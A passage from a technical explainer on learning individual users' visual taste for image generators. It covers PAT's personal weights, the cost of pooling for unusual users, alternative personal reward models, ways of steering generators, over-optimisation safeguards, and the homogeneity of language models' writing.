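where s₁ to s₅₀ are the evaluator's scores. PAT puts the difference between two pictures' weighted sums into the Bradley–Terry formula. Imagine only three dimensions, which happen to match grain, saturation and outlines, and give Ruth weights of 1.2, −0.8 and 0.1. If picture A scores 1 higher than picture B on grain, 0.5 lower on saturation and 1 lower on outlines, its advantage for her is 1.2 + 0.4 − 0.1 = 1.5, and she should pick it about 82% of the time. With weights of −0.6, 0.9 and 0.8, Omar would pick it about 14% of the time.

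To fit the weights, PAT looks for the λ that maximises

(sum of the log probabilities of the user's actual choices) − γ × (sum of the squared weights)

The second term is needed because there are still more weights (50) than choices (40). It penalizes large weights, so a weight grows only if several choices support it, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. Accuracy peaked at about 77.3% with γ at 0.03 and fell to about 74.7% with γ at 1, where the weights could hardly change.

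The full version of PAT adds pooling by splitting each person's weights in two:

λ (user) = G + b (user)

G is a set of weights common to everyone, and b is the user's deviation from it. PAT estimates G and all the deviations together, and the penalty now applies only to the deviations. A user with no recorded choices gets G, and her weights move away from it as her choices accumulate. PAT also alternates between fitting the weights and updating the evaluator, so that the 50 scores come to measure the qualities on which these users' tastes differ.

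### How many choices the weights predict

Bai and colleagues tested PAT on the 631 Pick-a-Pic users with the most comparisons. They held out 50 pairs from each user, fitted the model on the rest, and repeated this with three different splits.

| Version of PAT | Held-out choices predicted |
|---|---|
| Full method | 77.1% |
| Each user's weights fitted separately | 76.7% |
| Evaluator not updated | 74.7% |
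| Separate fitting, evaluator not updated | 74.0% |
| One set of weights for everyone | 69.5% |
| One set of weights, evaluator not updated | 65.9% |

Out of 50 choices, personal weights get about 39 right and shared weights about 35. Personal weights did better at every amount of data, by 5.5 to 7.9 percentage points. The autoencoder contributes little, since principal component analysis, a standard linear compression method, reached 76.6% with the same number of dimensions. Using more than 50 dimensions did not improve results further.

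Most of these users had given more than a few judgements. After the 50 test pairs were set aside, 390 of the 631 users had over 60 pairs left for training, and only 66 had between 11 and 20. All 631 also contributed to the evaluator's updates, so the test doesn't cover a person who arrives after training.

Some of the accuracy may not come from taste either. Pick-a-Pic users wrote their own prompts and could make several comparisons for each one. Bai and colleagues describe holding out pairs, not whole prompts. If Ruth compared ten pictures of a cabin for a ghost story, and her comparisons were divided between training and test, the model could score well by learning that she wanted this cabin dark. Holding out whole prompts would separate her taste from what she wanted for this particular picture.

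A model can predict choices well even when its weights are wrong. In a preliminary experiment, the researchers invented five users with known weights on five existing measures, such as colourfulness and PickScore, and fitted each user's weights from 100 choices. The fitted weights predicted 89% to 91% of new choices. Yet for one user whose true weights were 0.24, 0.11, 0.18, 0.25 and 0.22, the fitted weights averaged 0.17, 0.00, 0.12, 0.27 and 0.44. The measures overlap, so a model can predict choices by using one in place of another. A tool that showed Ruth such weights to explain her taste might give her the wrong reasons.

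### Judging the pictures without the users

A model that ranks existing pictures well may still be a poor guide for making new ones. Bai and colleagues tested this by generating ten pictures for each user with Stable Diffusion 3.5. They left the generator unchanged and searched for starting noise that led to a high personal score. The judge preferred PAT's picture to the one made without personalisation in 63.0% of comparisons.

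GPT-5.5 judged the pictures, and the users never saw them. It first read ten of a user's past choices and wrote a profile of that person's taste, then chose the picture that fitted the profile better, under instructions to ignore image quality. The 63.0% therefore measures agreement with a model's description of the user, which could be wrong, and a real user would not ignore quality. PAT showed no consistent advantage on general-purpose quality scores, which suggests that GPT-5.5 was not favouring its pictures for being more polished.

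Two other methods did worse than PAT with the same judge. Adding a written taste profile to the prompt won 55.7% of comparisons against the ordinary generator, and PPD, which fine-tunes the generator to accept a summary of the user's preferences, won 58.5%. But PPD's summary drew on only four past choices per user, while PAT had at least 11 and usually more than 60. PAT may have done better partly because it had more evidence.

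### What pooling costs an unusual user

Pooling helps most people when data are scarce, but it makes the model less accurate for someone with unusual taste. A simplified linear model shows this with a single weight, for how much a person likes a polished finish. Suppose the population's average weight is +1 and Ruth's true weight is −1. The standard deviation across people is 1, so about one person in six has a negative weight and about one in 44 has a weight as low as Ruth's. Each of Ruth's judgements measures her weight directly, with a noise variance of 4.

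The best estimate for a randomly chosen person is a weighted average of the population's weight and her own readings. The population counts for as many judgements as the noise variance divided by the variance between people, here 4/1 = 4. After n judgements the estimate is

(4 × population weight + n × average of her readings) / (4 + n)

For Ruth, this comes to (4 − n)/(4 + n) on average.

| Judgements | Expected estimate with pooling | Chance of the wrong sign with pooling | Chance of the wrong sign without pooling |
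|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.60 | 93% | 31% |
| 4 | 0 | 50% | 16% |
| 8 | −0.33 | 24% | 8% |
| 16 | −0.60 | 7% | 2% |

For the first three judgements, the tool can be expected to make Ruth's pictures more polished, as most people would want, although her answers favour less polish. After four, the expected estimate is 0, which favours neither finish. After 16, the estimate correctly favours less polish but still understates how strong her preference is.

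A developer would probably pool anyway, because after four judgements pooling cuts the average squared error across the population from 1 to 0.5 and gives a more accurate estimate for about 92% of people. Ruth's error, however, rises from 1 to 1.25. The method is working as designed, but it gives less accurate estimates for the people whose taste a generic model already serves worst.

In a real system the majority's influence may last longer. PAT has 50 weights to learn, and a choice between two equally polished pictures gives no information about the weight for polish. A choice also gives less information than a direct reading would. Ruth might need many more than 16 comparisons.

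The results for PAT don't show how much unusual users lose, because they are averages over groups of users. They also don't isolate the benefit of pooling. Estimating everyone's weights together added 1.1 points for users with 21 to 30 training pairs and 0.7 for those with 31 to 60, but nothing for those with the fewest, where pooling should matter most. The likely reason is that the version that fitted each user separately also pulled their weights toward a global set, so both versions used pooling.

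Developers can reduce this problem by measuring how much people differ on each dimension. If the standard deviation in the example were 2, the population would carry only as much weight as one judgement, and Ruth's expected estimate would reach −0.6 after four judgements. They can also ask early about the dimensions on which people differ most, and report accuracy separately for the users furthest from the average.

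### Other ways to represent a person

PAT represents each user as weights on shared dimensions. Other personal reward models represent users differently, which affects how quickly they can adapt to a new user.

| Design | What it stores about a person | How it adds a new user |
|---|---|---|
| Learned user embedding | A list of numbers tied to that user | Further training on the new user's ratings |
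| Variational preference learning | A probability distribution over a hidden list of numbers | An encoder reads a few labelled pairs |
| Reward features | Weights on features learned from many users | A quick fit to 10 to 30 choices |
| Vision-language model | Written explanations of past choices | The model reads the choices, with no training |

A learned user embedding is the simplest design. Each person in the training data gets a list of numbers, and training adjusts the lists along with the rest of the model. Chen, Strafforello and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the Role of Individual Differences in Current Approaches* that one such method can't score pictures for anyone outside the training data. Even for people in the training data, Maerten and colleagues found that their own predictor, which takes the user into account, struggled where users strongly disagreed.

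Variational preference learning avoids retraining for each new person. In *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) train an encoder that takes several of a person's choices and estimates her hidden list of numbers, with a measure of the estimate's uncertainty. A second network uses the list to score new outputs. Training also penalises lists that are far from a common starting distribution, so this design also pools information across people.

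The measure of uncertainty helps in choosing questions. In simulated robot tasks, asking the most informative questions halved the number needed for the same performance. In tests on text, with simulated users who cared either about helpfulness or about honesty, the method predicted 74.8% of choices, against 49.8% for a single reward model. With four kinds of user, the figures were 61.5% and 53.5%. Poddar and colleagues had removed the cases on which all users agreed, which makes a single model look worse than it would in ordinary use. The drop from two kinds of user to four also suggests that the method may predict less well for image tools, because people's tastes in pictures are unlikely to fall into only four kinds.

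*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) uses the same weighted sum as PAT but needs no list of attributes. The training data records who made each choice, and the model learns the features that best explain how those people differ. For a new person, the features stay fixed and only the weights change. The paper tests this on text with 500 simulated new people, who each liked or disliked 13 measurable properties, such as length and the number of adverbs. After ten choices from a person, the model could predict about 70% of that person's new ones.

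They also tried the shortcut of refitting only the last layer of an ordinary reward model for each user. This did no better than the model without personalisation. The training had never distinguished between people, so the model had apparently not learned the features on which they differ. Refitting an image reward model such as HPSv3 could fail for the same reason. This may also explain why PAT gained about 2.5 points from updating its evaluator while fitting users' weights.

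Their mathematical analysis implies that, if a developer can collect only a fixed number of training comparisons, it is better to spread them over many people than to question a few people at length. More answers from the same people can't make up for tastes missing from the group. In one test that followed Poddar and colleagues' procedure, the two methods performed almost equally, with reward features at 61.6% and variational preference learning at 61.5%.

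A vision-language model can describe a person's taste in words instead of numbers. *Personalized Reward Modeling for Text-to-Image Generation* (Lee, Heo and Lee, 2025) introduces PIGReward, which is built from two copies of one such model. The first copy reads each of the user's past choices and explains in writing why she preferred that picture. The second reads these explanations, generates criteria that seem to matter to her, scores two new pictures on each criterion, and adds up the scores. For Ruth, the criteria might include "looks found, not staged", which no fixed list of attributes would contain.

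On a new set of rankings from 75 user records, PIGReward predicted 84.9% of choices. GPT-4o, given the same past choices, predicted 64.2%. Nearly all the percentages reported for this test are multiples of 1/53, which suggests that the test had only about 53 comparisons. The margin of error on 84.9% would then be about ten points either way. The researchers had also dropped sets of pictures that people seemed unlikely to disagree about. On Pick-a-Pic, PIGReward predicted 63.8% of choices, only slightly more than the 61.5% predicted by the same vision-language model without the extra training.

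PAT's 77% on Pick-a-Pic is not directly comparable with PIGReward's result. PIGReward was given eight past choices per user and had no training on that user, while PAT had more choices from most users and had updated its evaluator on them. Lee and colleagues say that Pick-a-Pic lacks distinct variation between users. PAT's gain from personal weights suggests that users do vary somewhat, unless much of the gain comes from repeated prompts.

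A fluent written explanation of someone's taste can be false. PIGReward's first model is trained to justify a choice it has already been given, so its reasons may be plausible but may not be Ruth's. Barreto and colleagues found that GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro predicted a simulated user's next choices no better than chance after being given ten earlier ones. The simulated users had odd tastes, such as a dislike of adverbs, and newer models may do better. The finding is still a reason to check GPT-5.5's taste profiles against people's real choices before relying on them to judge PAT.

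For a tool with a few dozen choices from each user, weights on shared features look like the best starting point because they are easy to fit and update. A written explanation is most useful as a check. The tool can show it to Ruth, and if she says it's wrong, her correction gives the tool more information than another comparison would.

### Demographic data as a starting guess

Before Omar has judged anything, a tool might have data on his age, schooling or experience with photography. Some predictors can use such details to score pictures for a person who has rated none. Chen and colleagues examined two of these predictors using 438 people's ratings of 31,220 photographs and 578 people's ratings of 11,723 artworks.

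People's scores differed most clearly by education, which fits Bourdieu's argument that education shapes taste. Experience came second, in photography for the photographs and in art for the artworks. The groups differed less over artworks than over photographs, and Chen and colleagues interpret this as a sign that taste in art is more individual. If so, demographics would be a less reliable guide to a person's taste in artworks, and a personal model would add more there.

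Chen and colleagues also improved such predictors by adding smaller random groups of raters, some with only two people, to the training data. A model trained only on each picture's average score from about 25 raters has to extrapolate to individuals, because its training examples describe only whole groups, such as one that is half men and half women. Adding the smaller groups improved its predictions for individuals by 20.9% without any fine-tuning on those individuals.

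These results don't show how many judgements a demographic detail can replace, but the simplified case above gives a rough idea. Suppose two equally large groups have average weights of +0.2 and −0.2 for a polished finish, with a standard deviation of 1 within each group. Guessing a person's preference from their group would be wrong 42% of the time, and knowing the group would reduce uncertainty about this weight as much as 0.15 of a judgement would. If the groups differed by the same amount on all 50 of PAT's dimensions, and each judgement informed the tool about one of them, knowing the group would replace about eight judgements, which Omar could make in under a minute at five seconds each.

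A demographic guess becomes a stereotype when the tool treats the group's average as a fact about the person. This can happen if the developer underestimates how much people vary within a group, because the group's average then outweighs too many of Omar's own judgements and he has to contradict it repeatedly. It can also happen if the tool shows him only pictures that his group tends to like, because he then can't choose anything else. Predictions are even weaker for groups missing from the data. The people who rated the photographs were between 18 and 40, so a prediction for someone of 70 would be little more than a guess.

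Demographic details, if a developer uses them at all, should be optional and visible, and the tool should give them little weight once the person has made real choices. Asking about experience with photography is easier to defend than asking about gender or age, because experience is closer to the subject and only education separated people's scores of photographs more.

Another possible starting guess is the same person's taste in something else. *XPASS-Vis* (Hayashi, Takahara and colleagues, 2026) had 129 people each rate hundreds of artworks, fashion photographs and landscape videos. It tested whether models trained on ratings from one domain could predict ratings in another, without training on any ratings from the second. The best method's predictions correlated with people's actual ratings at 0.28, about 60% of the correlation achieved by a model trained on the second domain.

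Hayashi and colleagues take this as encouraging evidence that personal taste carries over, but some of the correlation may come from shared taste. Agreement between raters was 0.19 to 0.24 in the three domains, so by the square-root rule given earlier, a perfect generic predictor could reach a correlation of about 0.44 to 0.49. To show that Ruth's ratings of paintings help predict which landscapes she will like, a test would have to compare predictions based on her ratings with predictions based on a stranger's.

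## Steering the generator with what was learned

A personal reward model can rank pictures that already exist. Steering means changing the generator's output so that new pictures score higher for a given person. To do that, a developer has to change the generator's prompt, internal calculations, starting noise or weights.

| Route | Prepared for each user | Extra work for each picture | Main weakness |
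|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting the prompt | A written taste profile | One call to a language model | The generator may ignore the words |
| Feeding in a user representation | A list of numbers | Very little | The generator needs added parts that can read the list |
| Optimising the starting noise | A personal reward model | Dozens of trial pictures | Slow, and limited to what the generator can already make |
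| Fine-tuning an add-on | A small file of extra weights | Very little | The generator may follow prompts less closely |
| Style reference | One or more pictures | Very little | Subjects can leak into the result |

### What the generator has to be able to make

Preference tuning, as described earlier, multiplies the original probability of each output by e^(score/β). If the untuned generator never makes a grainy cabin, the probability of one stays zero after tuning, however much Ruth likes grain. If one cabin in a million is grainy, making half of them grainy takes a multiplier of about a million, so grainy cabins' score advantage divided by β has to be about 13.8. Tuning that strongly also magnifies every mistake in the score.

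Training can reduce this variety before anyone tries to steer the generator. *Ranking-based Preference Optimization for Diffusion Models from Implicit User Feedback* (2025) describes a tuning method that learns by comparing the generator's own samples. Fine-tuning the generator on expert examples before using this method brought its samples closer to people's preferences but also made them more alike, which left the method less to learn from.

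Krea designed its Krea 2 models with this problem in mind. In the company's own account, Lee and colleagues say the team used aesthetic scores only to discard extremely poor images, never to show the model high-scoring images more often. They argue that even an undesirable image is useful if its caption is accurate, because a model that has learned the undesirable look can later be steered away from it. They also excluded AI-generated images from this stage, having found that even a small proportion biases the output. They don't compare Krea 2 with a version that was shown high-scoring images more often, so the benefit of the policy is unmeasured. Later stages also work against the policy, since the team fine-tuned the model on highly aesthetic images and then trained it to maximize a general aesthetic reward.

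### Rewriting the prompt

The simplest method is to turn the taste profile into words and add them to the prompt. This costs almost nothing per user and works with closed generators, which often accept only a prompt. Ruth can also read the added words and delete any she dislikes.

Krea 2 has a prompt expander, a language model that turns a short request into a detailed description. To train it, Krea's team took detailed captions and had another language model write the short, vague requests a user might have typed for each one. The expander learned to recover the caption from the request. The team then trained it further with rewards for the quality of the resulting pictures and for staying faithful to the request. These rewards are generic, but a developer could replace the picture-quality reward with Ruth's personal reward model.

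A developer can also search for good wording without training anything. Suppose a language model writes eight versions of "a cabin by a lake at dusk", and the generator makes four pictures from each. Ruth's reward model scores all 32, and the language model writes eight more versions based on the two with the best average scores. Averaging over four pictures keeps one lucky picture from deciding the result. Three rounds take 96 pictures, which is a lot for one request. But if the winning phrase also raises scores for kitchens and portraits, the tool can reuse it, and the search soon adds little computation per picture.

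*Instant Preference Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that starts from one picture the user likes. A vision-language model extracts keywords for the picture's style, mood, theme and visual elements, and writes a richer prompt. The system also encodes the keywords and the prompt as vectors, removes any part of the keyword vector that points in the same direction as the prompt vector, and adds the rest to the prompt vector. If the prompt is (1, 0) and the keywords are (0.6, 0.8), the system keeps only (0, 0.8) from the keywords. It multiplies this by 0.7, the strength the researchers used, and adds it to the prompt to get (1, 0.56), which leaves the prompt's own component at 1.

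However, their vision-language model also adds objects that suit the preference. In one example, it adds broken cars to a picture along with black and grey colours. If Ruth supplied a grainy photograph of a harbour, she might get boats in the picture of her cabin when she only wanted the grain.

### Feeding the taste model into the generator

Some taste is hard to put into words, so several systems give the generator numbers instead. *Personalized Preference Fine-tuning of Diffusion Models* (Dang, Singh and colleagues, 2025) presents PPD, which trains one generator to serve many users. According to the survey *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (2025), a vision-language model turns a few of a user's pairwise comparisons into a list of numbers, which the generator receives through cross-attention. This is the mechanism by which each part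 of an unfinished picture draws information from the encoded prompt.

The training method is Direct Preference Optimization. The supplement to *Personalized Preference Fine-tuning of Diffusion Models* starts from the familiar objective of a high score minus β times the distance from the original generator. At the best solution, a picture's score equals

β × log(tuned probability / original probability)

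plus a constant that is the same for every picture made from that prompt. Developers can put this expression into the Bradley–Terry formula and adjust the generator until it predicts people's choices. PPD does so with the user's list as an extra input, so the generator can learn to favour the grainy picture when it receives Ruth's list and the clean one when it receives Omar's. A new user needs only a few comparisons and no further training.

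Representing a person's taste as numbers may work only slightly better than describing it in words. In Bai and colleagues' test, which used GPT-5.5 as the judge, PPD's win rate was about three points higher than that of a written profile added to the prompt. Both methods had roughly the same evidence about each user.

*PrefGen* (Mo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) steers the generator with three lists of numbers. The first two come from a vision-language model that processes 6 to 14 pictures a user has marked as liked or disliked. The model was trained to predict such marks. Its middle layers, which best distinguish one user from another, supply the first list, and its top layers, which best separate a user's likes from their dislikes, supply the second. The third list describes a single liked picture. The generator keeps its original weights and receives all three lists through an added cross-attention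 branch.

Most of PrefGen's training data came from about 50,000 users simulated by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On preference sets from 38 real people, its pictures scored 76.8 for fit to taste, compared with 69.4 for the best of six rivals. But this test favours PrefGen, because the vision-language model that scored the pictures also supplies PrefGen's lists. The researchers had also filtered out real images that scored low on a generic reward model, which probably removed some unusual tastes. In a separate test, fifteen people with experience in visual design preferred PrefGen's pictures in more than 63% of comparisons with each rival. But they inferred the user's taste from reference pictures, and the users themselves did not judge the results.

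Much of the personal style in PrefGen's pictures seems to come from a single picture the user liked, which raises doubts about how much the complicated parts contribute. In one of PrefGen's own checks, its pictures scored 59.2 for stylistic similarity to what the user liked. Replacing the single liked picture with another user's lowered the score to 53.3, while replacing either of the other lists lowered it by less than one point.

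*Premier* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) learns each user's list directly. The researchers used 40 to 80 liked pictures from each of 1,000 users, and adjusted the users' lists and a pair of adapters together until the generator could reproduce the pictures. The adapters combine the user's list with each word of the prompt, so Ruth's taste can affect "lake" and "dusk" differently.

At first the adapters learned a generic preference and gave different users similar pictures. Premier fixed this with a dispersion loss, a penalty for treating users alike. On a scoring model from ViPer, the ordinary generator's pictures scored 0.395 and Premier's scored 0.689. Without the penalty, Premier's scored only 0.450, so more than four fifths of the gain depended on it.

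A new user supplies eight liked pictures, and Premier describes their taste as a mixture of the 1,000 existing lists, which is another form of pooling. The mixture gave better results than learning a fresh list when the user had fewer than eight pictures, but a fresh list scored higher when there were many more. The mixture also depends on who is in the training group, so if nobody in it shares Ruth's taste, no mixture will reproduce that taste exactly. In a smaller test, the score fell from 0.70 to 0.50 with 100 training users instead of 1,000.

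Premier's evaluation has the same gap as PrefGen's. The users came from the PrefGen team's data, which is mostly simulated. ViPer's scoring model and 40 human experts, who looked at six of each user's liked pictures, judged the results. The researchers also tested four "real-world" preferences, each represented by pictures from one game or cartoon, and counted the generated characters' resemblance to the originals as a success. A fan may want that resemblance, but the test doesn't separate taste from subject matter.

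### Searching for better starting noise

Different starting noise gives a different picture for the same prompt. PAT, the system that learns 50 weights for each user, searches for noise that leads to a high personal score. It makes a picture, scores it, and calculates how a small change to each number in the noise would alter the score. Then it moves all the numbers slightly in the direction that raises the score:

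new noise = old noise + step size × gradient of the score

PAT repeats this 30 times. Each picture takes 30 denoising steps, so one finished picture takes about 900 steps, plus the gradient calculations. Ruth would wait at least 30 times as long as usual. In return, the developer can leave the generator unchanged and use a new version of Ruth's weights as soon as she makes another choice.

The search can alter pictures a good deal without changing the prompt. In Bai and colleagues' examples, giving colourfulness more weight made pictures more vivid, and other weights produced muted palettes and different buildings. But the generator stays the same, so the search can only find looks that the generator can already produce from some noise.

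This route also needs access to the generator's internal calculations and a score that changes smoothly with the picture, so a written judgement from a vision-language model would not work. Without a smooth score, the developer can make 16 pictures from random noise and keep the one with the highest score. If the scores follow a bell curve, that picture will score about 1.8 standard deviations above average. If the score correlates at 0.5 with what Ruth likes, her liking for it will be about 0.9 standard deviations above average.

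### Training on her pictures, or showing one

Fine-tuning can make the generator produce a look that it otherwise rarely or never produces. Changing all its weights for every user would be expensive, so developers usually train a LoRA, a small add-on that leaves the original weights unchanged. For a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 weights, full fine-tuning would adjust a million numbers. The smallest LoRA learns only 2,000, a column and a row of 1,000 each, and multiplies them together to get a change to the whole grid.

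Wang and colleagues trained such an add-on for each test user on the same eight pictures that Premier received.

| | LoRA for each user | Premier |
|---|---|---|
| Fit to taste, by ViPer's scoring model | 0.710 | 0.689 |
| Match to the prompt (ordinary generator: 0.309) | 0.301 | 0.318 |
| Training time per user | 1.2 hours | 30 minutes |
| Storage per user | 10.7 MB | 61 KB |

The LoRA fitted the users' taste slightly better but followed prompts less well. It drew two aeroplanes when asked for three. Premier also needs 1.8 GB of adapters that all users share, so it saves storage only for a service with more than about 170 users. The LoRA would take up far less space on Ruth's own computer, where she is the only user.

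A person's portfolio may supply hundreds of training examples, but it shows what they make, which can differ from what they like. If Ruth is a wedding photographer who photographs lakes on holiday, an add-on trained on her portfolio may put confetti in pictures of lakes. Accurate captions help, because if they mention the confetti, the add-on can learn to associate it with that word and not with her style. Portfolios also rarely include anything the person dislikes.

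A style reference is a picture, supplied with the prompt, whose look the generator is meant to copy. It needs no training for the individual user. Lee and colleagues say that Krea 2 can mix several references and adjust the strength of each one continuously. They say that one of the most common failures is the reference's subject leaking into the new image, but they give no measurements of how often this still happens.

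Other teams' comparisons suggest that one good reference picture can bring a generator's output much closer to a person's taste. In Premier's main test, a style-transfer method called InstantStyle came second, scoring 0.628 from a single liked picture. ViPer scored 0.516 from eight, although it had to use automatic captions because there were no user comments. On a second dataset, where individual users liked more varied pictures, Premier scored 0.720 and an image model called Bagel scored 0.715 from one picture, but Bagel matched the prompts much less well.

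### One prompt by two routes

Suppose Ruth types "a cabin by a lake at dusk", and her taste profile has the three weights used earlier: 1.2 for grain, −0.8 for saturation and 0.1 for outlines. The tool could apply this profile by adjusting the prompt or the noise.

A language model might rewrite the prompt by translating the weights into "35mm photograph, heavy film grain, muted colours". It leaves out outlines because their weight is so small. The translation also loses detail, because a saturation weight of −0.5 would probably become "muted" too. The generator then makes one picture in the usual time. If it follows prompts well, the picture changes from a glossy image to a grainy photograph in a single step. If it resembles DanceFlux, the heavily tuned generator that hardly responded to unusual prompts, Ruth may see another glossy cabin.

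The tool optimises the noise and leaves the prompt unchanged. The first picture is probably glossy, because that is the default. Over 30 rounds, the tool uses the exact weights to search for pictures with a little more grain and a little less saturation. It will accept up to 1.5 extra units of saturation for one extra unit of grain (1.2 / 0.8 = 1.5). The result may be a dimmer, quieter cabin. But if nearly all noise produces glossy pictures for this prompt, 30 small steps may never reach a grainy one.

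The two routes work well together. The added words can move the generator to grainy photographs, and the noise search can then find the ones whose colour and framing suit Ruth. She can still delete "35mm" if it's wrong, which she couldn't do with optimised noise.

### When the score rises and the picture gets worse

Over-optimisation means pushing a score so far that outputs get worse by the standard the score was meant to track. It happens because a reward model is reliable only for pictures like those it learned from. Suppose g is the amount of grain in a picture, with 0 for the generator's average picture. Ruth's real liking is 1.2g − 0.2g², because she likes some grain but too much hides the cabin. If all the pictures she compared had g between 0 and 1, a straight line fits her choices well, and the model learns a score of g.

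| Grain | Model's score | Ruth's real liking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.8 |
| 6 | 6 | 0 |
| 8 | 8 | −3.2 |

The score keeps rising after Ruth starts to like the pictures less. If people preferred the slightly more vivid picture in most training pairs, the score also keeps rising with saturation, and the generator produces neon grass. Personal models are especially prone to this because they are fitted to so few choices. In the experiment with invented users, one fitted weight was twice its true value, yet the model still predicted about nine choices in ten. An error like that does little harm when the model ranks two pictures, but a generator steered by it would push twice as hard as it should on that quality.

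Repetition, by contrast, occurs because a reward model scores one picture at a time, so 20 near-copies of the best cabin score higher than 20 varied ones. Krea's team saw this in their prompt expander, which tended to settle on a single safe style. They added a reward for variety within each group of pictures. When they reduced its weight during training, the results soon became less varied again, so they kept the reward throughout training.

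A developer can detect over-optimisation by tracking a measure that the training doesn't reward. *Calibrated Multi-Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2025) reports tuning a generator on an aesthetic score with Direct Preference Optimization. The resulting aesthetic score was competitive with that of the paper's own method, but a separate measure of how well pictures matched their prompts dropped sharply. Krea's team found that training on aesthetics and prompt-following alone could produce images that looked plausible at first glance but had extra fingers or distorted text. General-purpose vision-language judges often missed these faults, so the team trained a separate model to catch them.

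The usual protection is a penalty, weighted by β, on distance from the original generator. If grain in the original pictures follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the best tuned generator has an average grain of 1/β. A β of 0.33 gives an average of about 3, which is ideal for Ruth, but a β of 0.1 gives 10, where her liking is −8. The developer couldn't tell which β to choose from her forty comparisons, because none of them included that much grain.

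Even with the penalty built in, Direct Preference Optimization can make both the preferred and the rejected picture less likely, because it rewards a growing gap between them. If the preferred picture's probability halves and the rejected one's falls to a tenth of what it was, the ratio of preferred to rejected still rises fivefold. Lee and colleagues saw this happen across different datasets. The model drifted away from its original range and began to produce fine-grained artefacts, so they changed the training objective to reduce the drift. By contrast, *Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models* (2025) finds that the same kind of tuning often changes the original generator only subtly.

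Early stopping is simpler. The developer saves the generator, or the noise, at intervals and keeps the last version saved before the independent measures get worse. PAT stops its noise search after 30 small steps. Its average scores for general quality and prompt match were almost the same as the ordinary generator's, so the search had probably not gone too far.

The most direct protection is a strength control that the user sets. *Steering Guidance for Personalized Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) uses the difference between the original and the fine-tuned generator to adjust the effect while a picture is being made. In the simplest version of this idea, each denoising step uses

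original prediction + strength × (fine-tuned prediction − original prediction)

At a strength of 0, Ruth gets the ordinary picture, at 1 the fine-tuned one, and above 1 an exaggerated one. Midjourney's stylize setting and the β in ViPer give users or developers similar control. If Ruth sees the same cabin at strengths of 0, 0.5, 1 and 1.5, she can find the strength above which she starts to like the picture less, which the reward model could not learn from her earlier choices.

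### Ten judgements, two hundred, or a portfolio

With ten judgements from Ruth, the tool should rewrite the prompt and offer one of the pictures she liked as a style reference. Both take little effort, and she can see and correct what the tool has assumed. PrefGen and Premier can also work with about ten pictures, if the developer has already trained their added parts. Compared with methods that use a single picture, their results make it hard to justify building them for one person. Whichever method it uses, the tool should steer the generator only weakly, because ten choices leave most of her taste unknown.

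A personal reward model becomes worth using once Ruth has made two hundred judgements. The tool can fit the model on 150 of them, check it on the other 50, and use it to choose from batches of pictures made from rewritten prompts. Noise optimisation is worth the wait for a picture that Ruth will print and hang, but not for a quick sketch. A service with thousands of users could instead learn a new Premier-style list for her, since two hundred judgements should include enough liked pictures to do so without the mixture.

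Having a portfolio is a reason to use a LoRA, particularly when the look is rare in the generator's output or hard to describe. Ruth should train it on pictures that vary in subject and have a look she would want again, leaving out work that followed a client's taste. Even twenty comparisons between pictures made with the LoRA at different strengths would then give evidence of what she doesn't like, which the portfolio lacks.

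## Learning personal taste in writing and music

Ruth can compare two pictures of a cabin in about five seconds, but comparing two pieces of writing takes much longer. *LiteraryTaste* (Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2025) paid readers to fill in a survey and compare 100 pairs of 150-word passages, and allowed two to five hours, or roughly one to three minutes a pair. Passages that short also don't show whether a reader likes how a plot unfolds.

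A writing tool also has to distinguish between what someone likes to read and how they write. Omar may love long Victorian novels and still write emails in five-word sentences. The tool should follow his taste as a reader when he asks for a bedtime story, and his own writing style when he asks for a reply to his landlord. If it had learned only from the books he likes, it would write the landlord a long email full of complex sentences.

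Text is easier for a user to edit than an image. If Ruth dislikes an adjective, she can delete it. She would make such edits anyway to get the text right, and each one shows where the tool went wrong.

### The default voice

*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) includes three short stories that a language model wrote when asked to open with the words "Without a goodbye". In all three, a woman called Elara vanishes and the second sentence begins "Her side of the bed was cold". According to *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026), Google's Gemma models often name characters Elara, while other models tend to use Elias. It also reports that Hamilton and Mimno traced a recurring pattern of Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in the data used for one open model's later training, which suggests that a few thousand documents can give a model a lasting habit.

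In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) measured such habits on a larger scale. They collected about 26,000 real requests with no single right answer, chose 100, and had each model answer every one 50 times. Their main results cover 25 models. To compare two answers, they converted each into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculated the vectors' cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. In 79% of cases, a model's 50 answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8, while answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

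Switching models added little variety. Answers from two different models had an average similarity between 0.71 and 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our" in advertisements for phone cases, and two Qwen models wrote exactly the same motto for a self-help page. When the researchers asked for a metaphor about time, most answers compared time to a river.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that unrelated requests are too easy a comparison, because any two sensible answers to the same request will share a topic, vocabulary and approximate length. They instead measured pairs of answers that gave different ideas in response to the same request, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of about 0.7, and 20% to 32% of them scored above 0.8.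 In one of Jiang and colleagues' tests, 61% of pairs scored above 0.8, which is two to three times the rate in this stricter baseline rather than hundreds of times.

Schaeffer and colleagues also correct the description of the time metaphors, in which Jiang and colleagues saw two clusters, a river and a weaver. When they labelled responses that Jiang's team had shared, 90.2% mentioned a river, 3.3% mentioned weaving, and many other ideas each appeared rarely. This makes the river look even more dominant. But people have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, and neither team has a usable sample of human answers to the same requests. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect one but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

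Models therefore do have a default voice, but nobody has shown how much narrower it is than the range of what people would write. It also varies by model and task. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models' output is more varied than the human data it is compared with.

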